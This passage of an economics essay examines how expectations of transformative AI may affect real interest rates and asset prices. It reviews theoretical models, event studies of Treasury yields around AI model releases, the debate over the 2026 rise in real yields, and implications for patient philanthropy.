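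The third difference is whether anyone insures workers against losing their wages. In the 2025 model, a government promise to give every household an equal share of the AI workers would end the contest for wealth and lower the one-year rate on Cotra's timelines from 9.85% to 3.05%. In Chen's model, a promise that let households keep their share of consumption would raise the safe rate from 10.4% to 13.7%. Chen argues that such transfers could work after a breakthrough even if they were very wasteful, because there would be so much more to distribute. The promise would affect interest rates now only if people believed it before the breakthrough.

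The 2026 model's assumptions look more realistic. Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier research in which different investors set the prices of safe and risky assets, and in which automation reduces workers' share of income. Ownership of AI companies is also very unequal. But this evidence supports the mechanism more than it supports a safe rate of zero, which depends on how badly workers expect to do and how much they can save, since workers without savings can't bid up bond prices.

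### A glut of savings

Rates could also end up low without anyone being afraid. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, divides the economy into workers, who spend everything they earn, and capital owners, who value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. As owners get richer, they spend a smaller share of their wealth. AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to owners, and their extra saving pushes the interest rate down.

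The size of the effect depends on θ, the strength of the owners' taste for wealth. If their consumption c is steady, they are content to hold their wealth W at a rate of return R = ρ − θc. They consume what the wealth earns, so c = RW. Putting the two together gives

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

For example, if ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If the owners' wealth then doubles, the rate falls to 1.3%.

Economists call this a savings glut. Fornaro and Wolf make a related argument about demand. Workers spend most of what they earn, so if AI reduces their income, total spending may weaken and the natural rate of interest may fall. Central banks might then be unable to cut rates far enough to prevent a slump.

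In Caballero's model, the interest rate rises before it falls. Owners overestimate what AI capital will earn and bid up its price, which leads companies to build more of it. The owners cut their own consumption to pay for the investment, and the demand for funds raises the interest rate. When they eventually learn that they were too optimistic, the price of capital drops. If companies have built enough capital by then, the economy stays at a higher level of capital with a lower interest rate. If the owners learn too soon, investment collapses and the economy returns to where it started.

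In a successful boom, companies add ordinary equipment along with AI, which raises wages even though workers' share of total income falls. This makes the savings glut a more hopeful explanation of low rates than Maresca's. But Caballero compares economies that have stopped growing, which leaves out the growth that raises rates in the Ramsey rule. The argument fits an AI boom that permanently enlarges the economy better than one that keeps it growing by 11% or 30% a year. Caballero also presents the numerical example as an illustration, not an estimate.

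### What an investor would do

If the 2025 model is right, the worst asset to own is a long-term bond bought before other people start to expect AI. If the 30-year yield rises from 3% to 12.22%, its level on Cotra's timelines with λ at 1, the price of a bond that pays $1,000 in 30 years falls from $412 to about $31. A summary posted under the forum version of the paper, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI expectations*, suggests that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, consider hedging against high interest rates if short timelines become widely accepted. Capital does better than bonds if AI arrives, but it earns less than lending until then.

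If the 2026 model is right, safe bonds pay almost nothing, and donors can infer little about AI from their yields. A low yield could mean that investors fear stagnation, or that they fear a boom in which many people will lose their wages.

In that model, the reward goes to people who own risky capital. Money that earns 20% a year doubles in about four years. Shareholders get that return for taking risks that people who depend on their wages are reluctant to take. A foundation or a wealthy donor has no wages to lose, so it needs the insurance of safe bonds less and can more easily bear the risk of holding shares.

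Today's share prices don't necessarily offer such a return. If dividends grew with the economy at 11% a year and shareholders required 20%, a share would cost only about 11 times its yearly dividend. Chen shows that the share prices of large American companies are historically high compared with their dividends. Shareholders must therefore expect dividends to grow much faster than 11% a year, or accept a return much lower than 20%.

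AI shares might even have lower average returns than other shares. In Chen's model, the breakthrough more than triples the dividends of listed AI companies and raises those of other companies by a fifth. The household is poorest after the breakthrough, so it buys AI shares as partial insurance and accepts a low average return. With a 1% yearly chance of the breakthrough, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares for each dollar of dividends. Whether AI shares earn a high return because they are risky or a low one because they offer protection depends on who holds them. A donor might also want them if they pay off when the donor's cause most needs money.

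In Caballero's model, investors' returns depend most on timing. The owners who pay for the boom lose money when prices correct, while anyone who buys long-term bonds during the boom, when rates are high, gains once rates fall. Long-term yields could start falling before then, since they depend on the rates investors expect after the boom. Caballero gives this as a reason good news about AI might lower long-term yields.

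## What bond yields did when new AI models were released

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether news about AI raises long-term yields, as the 2023 argument implies, or lowers them. They looked at US government bonds around the days when AI companies released new models.

The July 2026 version of the study covers 31 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The releases run from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Two of the models came out on the same day, so there are 30 release dates. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers.

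### Separating overlapping releases

The simplest method is to average the change in yields around all the releases. Andrews and Farboodi start measuring thirty trading days (about six weeks) before each release, because outsiders often see a model early. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. On this average, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release.

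But the releases came so close together that a simple average counts the same yield movements several times. Each window covers 61 trading days, and 16 of the 30 dates were in 2025. Those 16 windows total 976 trading days, but the year had only about 250, so an average trading day in 2025 fell in roughly four windows.

Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression. It assumes that every release affects yields in the same pattern, with one effect on the day of the release, another on the day after, and so on for each day from −30 to +30. When windows overlap, the effects add up. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, three trading days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The change in yields that day is then

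change = α₀ + α₃ + effects of other nearby releases + everything else

where α₀ is the effect on the day of a release and α₃ is the effect three days later. The regression finds the 61 values of α that best fit the daily changes over the whole period, and their sum is the total change around a typical release. If some releases matter much more than others, the method mixes up their effects, but Andrews and Farboodi prefer an imperfect correction to none.

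### Whether luck could explain the fall

Yields move all the time, so 30 release dates could coincide with falls by chance. In their first test, Andrews and Farboodi draw 30 random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and rerun the regression, repeating this 5,000 times. If hardly any of the random sets show as large a change as the real dates, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is effectively random.

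Release dates may not be independent of one another, because companies respond to each other. OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within one week in November 2025. The second test allows for this by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the yield history by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This preserves the spacing between releases but pairs them with yields from other dates. The test assumes that yields behaved in the same way throughout the period. It also needs data for 199 trading days after the last release it includes, so it can use only 22 of the dates.

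Both tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. Researchers usually count a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With so many maturities and two kinds of bond, a few yields would seem to react just by chance, so Andrews and Farboodi also calculate p-values that correct for this. The table gives the corrected values for windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of a release. It also separates releases that made forecasters expect faster progress in AI from those that made them expect slower progress.

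| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all the releases together, the evidence is borderline. Only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, and testing two windows gives two chances to get a value that low. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value to allow for this, which raises it from 0.039 to 0.078.

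Yields only start to fall 10 to 15 days before a release, so the wider window may mostly add noise, which is a reason to trust the narrower one. But most of the fall also seems to happen before the public has seen the model, so the releases can explain it only if news of them leaked or investors anticipated them.

### Good news and lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases into good and bad news using a Metaculus question about when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. The median forecast moved to an earlier date at about the time of 17 releases, the "faster" ones, and to a later date at about the time of the other 13.

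Yields fell around the faster releases but did not change detectably around the slower ones. The evidence for the fall is much stronger than in the whole sample. A third test accounts for how far the forecasts moved. It ranks the releases by the change in the forecast and by the change in yields, then compares the two rankings. For ten-year TIPS in the narrower window, the correlation was 0.61, so the more a release brought the expected date forward, the more yields tended to fall. The corrected p-value across all the bonds was 0.003. In the wider window it was 0.441, which is no evidence of a relationship.

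Yields fell on good news, although the Ramsey rule implies that they should have risen. Andrews called the fall "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*.

Yields also did not rise around the slower releases, which is odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were still good news, but less so than the others. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 points around the slower ones. Nearly all of these changes happened in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was soon above 95% and had little room to rise.

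### The fall in a simple model

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the fall with a model close to the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg. They use TIPS yields to calculate the real interest rates investors will accept for lending in each of years 11 to 20. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release. If σ is 2, the fall could mean that investors expected annual growth to be 0.049 points lower. It could also mean that ρ fell by 0.098 points, because investors thought extinction, or such abundance that nobody needs money, was less likely in any given year.

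Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates by making people save more as a precaution. But if people are unsure about the economy's permanent growth rate, their uncertainty about living standards builds up over time, so it should lower rates most for the most distant years. Rates fell by about the same amount for all ten years, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty contributed little to the fall.

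They also checked whether a lower risk of extreme outcomes could explain the whole fall in yields. An ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS due on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a lower risk of extinction should raise both prices by the same percentage. But long-term ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS, so something else must have changed too. Lower expected inflation is a plausible explanation.

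The model's estimates are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the growth people normally expect. Under the other interpretation, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. A probability can't go below zero, so investors in 2022 must have thought the chance was at least 2.93% a year, or about 45% over twenty years. That is hard to reconcile with the former hedge fund trader's comment that nobody in the market discussed such things. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the estimates may seem surprisingly large and that some of the model's assumptions are implausible.

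### What changed after the first version

Andrews and Farboodi's first version, from July 2025, covered 15 AI model releases from 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average, which in their economic model implied a drop of 0.132 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. They concluded that new models might have made investors more pessimistic. In 2026 they conclude only that investors may take transformative AI seriously, and leave open whether those investors expect more growth or less.

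The pattern across maturities also changed between versions of the paper. In their 2025 abstract, Andrews and Farboodi described yield movements concentrated in longer-term bonds, and Farboodi told MIT Sloan that the lack of large changes in short-term yields suggested investors expected the effects in a few years. In the 2026 version, the fall in Treasury yields around faster releases varies little with maturity, and the fall in TIPS yields is largest for short-term bonds. Beliefs about a distant transformation should hardly affect a two-year bond, so a fall in its yield looks more like a change in what investors expect of the economy or the central bank in the near future.

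The result for faster releases held up well in other checks. One worry was that GPT-4 and Claude 1 were released on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out that date, or any other single date, gives similar results, although leaving out certain combinations of two or three makes the fall in long-term yields statistically insignificant. The fall remains significant after allowing for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It also remains significant when the random dates come only from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings or Treasury auctions.

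Share prices are a reason to doubt that the releases caused the fall in yields. Neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved much more around releases than around random dates, even though lower yields alone should have raised share prices somewhat. If the releases contained news important enough to move the market for US government debt, it is strange that Nvidia's shares didn't clearly respond.

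### Open models and closed models

All the models in the main 2026 sample are closed, meaning that the companies sell access to the trained model but don't release it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 24 closed models and 23 open ones, from companies including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around the closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around the open ones. Across all the releases, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

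If every closed release permanently lowered yields by ten basis points, thirty of them would lower yields by three percentage points. Long-term yields did not fall by nearly that much between 2022 and 2025, so something else would have to have pushed them up. Björkegren's finding would help explain this, because open releases could have caused part of the increase.

It is harder to explain why two versions of much the same technology would have opposite effects. Björkegren suggests that a wider range of firms can build on open models, and that they may need to borrow to invest. Investors may also care about who will profit. If closed models concentrate wealth among a few owners and open ones spread it, the pattern would fit Maresca's 2026 model, in which people who expect to lose out buy safe bonds. Or the release dates may have coincided with other news that moved the bond market.

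The difference between open and closed releases is statistically stronger (p below 0.01) than the rise around open releases. Some of Björkegren's tests can't distinguish that rise from the general trend in yields. Björkegren also split the releases by the model's quality, how far it was behind the best one available, and the direction of the Metaculus forecast, and split the open models by whether they were Chinese. None of these splits made a meaningful difference. Trying several splits makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance, so the result for open models needs confirmation from later releases.

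Among closed models alone, Björkegren's estimates suggest that yields fell more when Metaculus forecasters brought their dates forward, which is consistent with Andrews and Farboodi, though the estimates are extremely imprecise. The comparison that showed no difference by Metaculus forecast mixed open and closed models.

### Whether AI makes government debt safer

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) think yields may have fallen because investors expect more growth. They argue that growth improves the government's finances, which makes its bonds a better investment.

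Bondholders depend on the government's primary surplus, which is tax revenue minus all spending except interest. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy, because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending responds much less. The cost of Medicare, for instance, depends on how many people turn 65, and pensions already being paid rise with prices instead of wages. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower over a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would have the opposite effect.

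Kung, Lustig and Paron apply these estimates to a 30-year budget forecast and calculate what the surpluses are worth today. An extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth raises the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or 4.2% of its market value, according to The Breakdown's *The AI bull case for bonds*. This estimate allows for the Ramsey rule, because they assume that in the long run real rates rise by about as much as growth. If rates didn't rise, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

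It is less clear how far yields would fall. Kung, Lustig and Paron give a fall of about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another, for the same 0.1 points of growth. A 4.2% price increase corresponds to a fall of 70 basis points for a bond due in six years and about 101 for one due in four. In *The silent wager*, a report for the German development bank KfW, Bales (2026) assumes a fall of 30 basis points and calls this an upper bound.

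With any of these figures, small changes in beliefs could explain the falls in yields. Kung, Lustig and Paron count 17 releases in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, and report an average fall in ten-year yields of 9 basis points over fifteen days. If 0.1 points of growth lowers yields by 70 basis points, each release raised expected growth by just over 0.01 points, and all 17 together raised it by about 0.2 points. With Bales's figure, the total is about 0.5 points. Either increase is much easier to believe than the 1.47-point cut in the simple model.

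Andrews and Farboodi looked for evidence of this in the price of insurance against a US government default, which moved little around the releases. This is a weak test of the argument, because Kung, Lustig and Paron don't expect the gain to come from a lower risk of default. They attribute 39 of the 101 basis points to lower expected inflation, 44 to a lower term premium and 17 to the extra amount investors will pay for the safety and convenience of Treasuries when the government issues fewer of them.

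The fall in TIPS yields is harder to explain. Lower expected inflation can't be the reason, because TIPS already protect their owners from inflation. Greater demand for the convenience of Treasuries should have widened the gap between their yields and those of corporate bonds, but Andrews and Farboodi found no such widening around faster releases. A lower term premium would therefore have to account for most of the fall.

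The argument also depends on what Congress does with the money. Kung, Lustig and Paron note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* similarly notes that much of the projected improvement assumes policymakers will handle spending differently than they have in the past. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, lists longer retirements and support for displaced workers among the new costs AI could create. Bove (2026) reports that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate AI could reduce the deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of this.

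### From a reaction to a belief

The study is fairly good evidence that bond yields fall around releases that bring forecasts of AI forward, but much weaker evidence about what investors believe. They may expect AI to slow growth, or they may expect it to speed growth up while also improving public finances, enriching people who save most of their wealth, or threatening the incomes of people who buy safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

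An event study also measures only changes in yields. A fall of ten basis points could come from investors who had given a boom a 20% chance and now give it slightly less, or from investors who have never considered a boom and now expect lower inflation. The study therefore can't show whether investors in 2022, when yields were low, had rejected transformative AI or had not thought about it.

Whatever made yields fall, a bet on higher interest rates would on average have lost money around the 17 releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner. Such a bet is supposed to pay off as other investors realize that AI is coming sooner.

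## The rise in real yields in 2026 and the dispute over its cause

Bond yields fell around model releases but rose over the whole period. By late 2026, long-term real yields were nearly twice as high as when Chow and colleagues made their argument. The table's 2022 figures come from Enna (2022), in *2022 in review*, and its 2026 figures come from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

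| US inflation-linked bond | December 29, 2022 | November 19, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year | 1.62% | 2.64% | +1.02 points |
| 10-year | 1.56% | 2.88% | +1.32 points |
| 30-year | 1.63% | 3.24% | +1.61 points |

The ten-year yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

More than half of the rise came before 2026. The 30-year yield averaged 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). It was only 2.73% in May 2026, so most of that year's increase came in the second half.

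In August the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%, which Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) describes as the highest at such a sale since 2001. The same month, Reuters's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that real yields across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. But real yields had reached similar levels before, when hardly any bond investor was thinking about transformative AI. The ten-year real yield was above 2% for most of 2006 and 2007 and was 2.89% in November 2008, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025).

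Expected inflation explains little of the recent rise in yields. The gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields, a common measure of expected inflation, was 2.16 percentage points in November at both ten and thirty years. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) found that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February was an increase in real yields.

Rates for distant years rose the most. A 30-year yield is roughly the average of the yearly rates investors require over the thirty years. With the 30-year yield at 3.24% and the 10-year yield at 2.88%, the implied rate for years 11 to 30 is (30 × 3.24 − 10 × 2.88)/20, or about 3.4% a year. At the end of 2022, it was about 1.7%. So a good explanation has to account for rates on lending that starts after 2036, as well as rates over the next few years.

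### Borrowing more and saving less

AI could raise real rates in two ways that are easy to confuse. Companies may borrow more now to build data centers, or households may save less because they expect AI to make them rich or kill them. The 2023 argument is only about household saving. A company will borrow to build if it expects enough customers over the next several years, even if it doesn't expect much faster growth across the whole economy.

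Higher investment demand and lower saving both raise the yield, so a rise in the yield could come from either. The amount of investment is a better clue. Leaving foreign lenders aside, a country can invest only what it saves. If companies want to build more, they bid up the interest rate, which draws out some extra saving, and total investment rises. If households save less, the interest rate also rises, but total investment falls because there is less money to lend. A bigger government deficit has the same effect, since the government borrows savings that companies could have used.

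Some cases fall between the two. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) lists pressures on rates, including spending by people whose shares have gone up. Those people are saving less because AI has made them richer, much as in the 2023 argument, but high share prices don't show that anyone expects explosive growth.

### Data centers

Robertson reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Investors and analysts told Reuters that this borrowing was a leading cause of higher yields, because buyers wanted a higher return for taking on so many new bonds. According to the Minneapolis Fed, capital spending by the five largest builders of AI data centers was $200 billion in 2024 and could approach $1 trillion by 2027. For comparison, total private investment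 in the US is about $5.5 trillion.

Yet private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018, because housing and some other construction have shrunk. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, concludes that AI has not yet increased total investment. The article therefore treats weak housing as offsetting the pressure from data centers.

If people are building fewer houses for reasons unrelated to data centers, the fall frees up savings for data centers, and interest rates need not rise. But if they are building fewer houses because data centers have made loans and building materials more expensive, the fall in housing reflects upward pressure on rates. When total saving is fixed, every extra dollar for data centers has to come from another project, and higher rates cause that project to be cut. Flat investment is consistent with both explanations. The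 article mentions that data centers may be drawing funds away from housing, but it attributes most of the weakness to the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation.

Data center construction is a poor explanation for the rise in distant real rates. Suppose the building boom lasts five years and raises real rates by two percentage points during that time. That adds only 2 × 5/30, or a third of a point, to a 30-year yield, and nothing to the rate for years 11 to 30. For the boom to raise distant rates, it would have to last for decades, or investors would have to demand a lasting premium for absorbing so many long-term bonds.

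### Deficits

Governments borrow much more than the AI companies do. Robertson put the US deficit for 2026 at $1.9 trillion, about 6% of the economy. At the pace of the first seven and a half months, the AI companies would sell about $350 billion of bonds in a year, less than a fifth of that deficit.

The economist Robin Brooks attributes the rise in yields almost entirely to the government deficit. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks 2026) compares net lending and borrowing by US households, financial firms, other companies and the government. In the internet boom of the early 2000s, non-financial companies went from lending to borrowing, and for a few years their borrowing accounted for all the money the country borrowed from abroad. But in the first quarter of 2026 they were still net lenders, while the government borrowed heavily.

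This is good evidence that the government takes up more of the country's savings than AI companies do, but weaker evidence about why yields rose. If a group of companies used to lend $100 billion and now lends $20 billion, it is still a net lender, but it supplies $80 billion less to the market. Similarly, a deficit that was already large can explain why yields are high, but it can explain this year's rise only if it grew or came to look harder to reverse. Brooks's figures also end in March, before the ten-year real yield climbed from an average of 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026).

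Brooks thinks investors are charging the US government a risk premium as its debt grows. That should raise the term premium rather than the short-term rates investors expect. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that the economist Tom Lawler compared three models and found expected short-term rates were the main factor behind much of the 2026 rise in ten-year yields. The models differed on the role of the term premium, so this evidence against Brooks's view is not conclusive.

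A simpler explanation for part of the rise, consistent with Lawler's finding, is that investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates. In November its overnight rate was 3.88%, while two-year Treasuries yielded 4.76%. Tipswatch traces most of the 2026 increase in real yields to an inflation shock, which would give the Fed a reason to raise rates. But the Fed's next few decisions should have little effect on rates after 2036.

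### The fall in AI shares as an experiment

AI shares fell sharply in the first week of November 2026, after the US midterm elections, as investors worried about stricter permits and rules for data centers. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treats the week as a natural experiment, an event that changes one suspected cause and leaves the others unchanged. If AI had been holding long-term yields up, they should have fallen with the shares.

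Brooks looks at the 10y10y forward rate, the rate for a ten-year loan that starts in ten years. Two-year and ten-year yields fell that week but the forward rate did not, so Brooks concludes that deficits are keeping it high.

A second test uses the jobs report of November 6. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, while forecasters had expected 70,000. The two-year yield rose by five basis points, at least as much as it usually does after a surprise of that size. Brooks argues that investors who thought American growth depended on AI would have ignored good news about jobs that week. But one day's movement in a two-year yield is weak evidence, especially since the report covered employment before shares fell.

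The forward rate is better evidence, but only about rates in the 2030s and 2040s. If companies borrow heavily for a few years and then stop, their borrowing should raise two-year and ten-year yields but not the forward rate. Bad news for data centers should then lower those yields and leave the forward rate unchanged, which is what happened that week. This gives some reason to think that data centers are not behind the high rates for the 2030s and 2040s, though they may still have raised two-year and ten-year yields.

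The week's events also affected the other causes, because the elections that worried AI investors changed who will write the next budgets. Bad news about AI may also be bad news about the deficit, if Kung, Lustig and Paron are right that growth pays for the debt. They calculate that one percentage point less growth would reduce the fundamental value of US government debt by 87%. Fear of an AI slowdown could then push the forward rate down through lower growth and up through weaker public finances, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

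Brooks also uses ordinary yields, which mix real rates with expected inflation. The ten-year real yield was 2.63% on November 6, below its October average, but was back at 2.91% a week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). If AI caused that week's fall in real yields, the quick reversal also needs an explanation.

An earlier scare had a different effect on yields. On October 15, after the bonds of the data-center company CoreWeave dropped below 80 cents on the dollar, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points and the 30-year yield by 10, even though two inflation reports that day had come in high. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, argues that investors were lowering their growth forecasts, and that strong growth had previously driven yields up. Because the 30-year yield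 fell as much as the ten-year yield, rates for distant years must have fallen too, a movement Brooks looked for in November but did not find. Yields may also have fallen because investors frightened by CoreWeave moved their money into safer assets.

Neither episode tests the 2023 argument, because investors can decide that data centers will lose money or take longer to get permits without changing their minds about whether AI will eventually transform the economy.

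### Fiscal, AI and monetary news since 2020

Christensen and Rudebusch use many events instead of one to study what raised the natural rate of interest, r*, which they measure as the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. They take daily estimates of r* from four statistical models of bond prices. All four estimates rose by about a percentage point or more between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025.

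They then list dates on which investors learned something important. The list has 52 dates for the federal budget, including official cost estimates of new laws, surprise deals in Congress and election results. It also has 26 AI release dates, mostly taken from Andrews and Farboodi, and the dates of the Federal Reserve's meetings for monetary policy. They take a three-day window around each date and add up the changes in r* inside the windows. If budget news had driven the rise, most of it should have happened in the budget windows.

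| Days counted | Average change in r* (basis points) | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| All days since the low | +116 | +96 to +147 |
| Around budget news | +23 | +17 to +34 |
| Around AI releases | −28 | −23 to −35 |
| Around Fed meetings | −23 | −6 to −39 |

Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, an effect that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Christensen and Rudebusch chose their budget dates generously, so they think this estimate is more likely too high than too low. The declines around AI releases are significant for three of the four models, mostly at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). If we ignore overlaps between windows, r* must have risen by about 1.4 points on days with no event from any of the three lists.

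They included Fed meetings because of Sebastian Hillenbrand's odd finding that nearly all of the decline in long-term yields from 1989 to 2021 happened in three-day windows around those meetings. Investors may have used the meetings to work out what other news meant for interest rates. If they still did, the effect of deficits or AI would show up at Fed meetings instead of on the day of the news. But since 2020 yields have fallen around the meetings while rising overall, so a delayed reaction at Fed meetings can't support either explanation for the rise.

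Deficits explain ordinary yields somewhat better than they explain r*. The paper's daily averages imply that the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 65 basis points in the budget windows, out of a total rise of roughly 220. That would fit Brooks's argument, because a risk premium raises yields without raising r*. But this estimate is also too noisy to rule out zero.

The AI result is about new models and gives little evidence about data centers. Investors learn about spending plans from company earnings calls and bond sales, which are not on the list. News of a better chatbot could lower r* even if news of a $50 billion building program raised it. Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that news about AI and budgets may reach investors gradually, through earnings calls and rumors, so three-day windows would miss it. Their data also end on September 30, 2025, before the latest increase in real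 yields.

They call the rise a puzzle and suspect that its causes are global, since r* seems to have gone up in many countries at once. One possible cause is that Asian exporters and oil producers are buying fewer Western bonds. Others are the cost of moving to clean energy and the memory of the inflation after the pandemic, which reduced the real value of government debt. A global cause would also fit the high British and German yields that Robertson reported, although an investor quoted there thought defense, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI.

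### The growth that a 3.24% yield implies

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the Ramsey rule alone sets the yield. Keeping ρ at 1%, growth is then

g = (r − ρ)/σ

| 30-year real yield | Implied growth, σ = 1 | Implied growth, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.63% (end of 2022) | 0.63% | 0.32% |
| 3.24% (November 2026) | 2.24% | 1.12% |

Growth of 2.24% a year is ordinary. An investment manager quoted by Robertson put current US growth at 1.5% to 2%. The 2022 figures are strange, because few people can have expected the economy to grow by only 0.6% a year for thirty years. On this reading, real yields have risen from puzzlingly low to about normal.

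People who expect transformative AI soon expect much faster growth. If growth stays at 2% for ten years and then jumps to the 30% used in the 2023 argument, it averages about 21% over thirty years. The rule then gives a yield of about 22% with σ at 1 and more than 40% with σ at 2. The Minneapolis Fed notes that some economists are exploring models in which growth exceeds 70%. Bond investors plainly aren't confident that growth will be anywhere near this fast.

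Investors could still think an AI boom has a fair chance of happening, since a modest probability moves yields so little. The probability implied by a yield of 3.24% depends on what the yield would be without AI. If it would be 3.0%, as in the earlier example of a boom in twenty years, the implied probability is about 7%. If it would still be 1.63%, AI must have caused the whole rise since 2022. That rise cuts the price of a bond paying $1,000 in thirty years from $616 to $384. Since a boom would make the bond nearly worthless, investors would have to put the probability of one at about 40%. This higher estimate is hard to believe because it assumes that deficits, data centers and the Federal Reserve contributed nothing to the rise.

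Uncertainty about growth would also make yields understate the growth investors expect, because it leads people to save more as a precaution. With σ at 2, a standard deviation of ten percentage points in growth lowers the rate by two points. A yield of 3.24% would then imply expected growth of 2.12% rather than 1.12%.

Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from investment, rather than bonds, that expectations of growth are high but very uncertain. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) describes the trillion dollars that big technology firms have committed as a bet that AI productivity will roughly triple within a few years. If the bet fails, the firms risk bankruptcy. A firm might make such a bet even if it thought it would probably lose, as long as the payoff from winning was large enough, so the spending doesn't prove that its managers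 consider a tripling likely.

Tripling in four years means growth of about 32% a year, close to the figure in the 2023 argument, but in AI rather than the whole economy. Cristina Arellano of the Minneapolis Fed points out that technology makes up about 15% of what the US produces but only 7% of what Americans consume, and the Ramsey rule depends on consumption. As a rough illustration, if that 7% tripled and nothing else changed, total consumption would rise by 14%. Spread over thirty years, with σ at 1, this would add less than half a percentage point to the 30-year yield. The technology firms could therefore be right about their own industry with little effect on bond yields.

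## Patient giving: when a higher return means spending less, and when it means spending more

The rise in real yields increases what a donor gains by waiting. At the 1.63% that 30-year TIPS paid at the end of 2022, $1 million grows to about $1.6 million of today's purchasing power over thirty years. At 3.24%, it grows to about $2.6 million. This larger gain is a reason to save more, but a higher return also makes the donor richer and able to give more away this year, so the donor should not necessarily save more.

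### Lending to impatient people

The best-known case for waiting comes from Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), he concluded that on standard assumptions a patient donor should invest most of the money in most circumstances. A patient donor is one who cares equally about people whenever they live.

Part of the ρ in the Ramsey rule is impatience. People would rather have a pleasure this year than an equal one next year, and they care less about their descendants than about themselves. Lenders therefore demand extra interest, which a patient donor collects without needing it. In a podcast interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020), Trammell gives the example of a 6% return in a world where doing someone the same amount of good gets 4% more expensive each year because people are getting richer. The other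 2% comes from impatience, and the donor gains it by waiting a year. The gain is about 22% over ten years and about sevenfold over a century.

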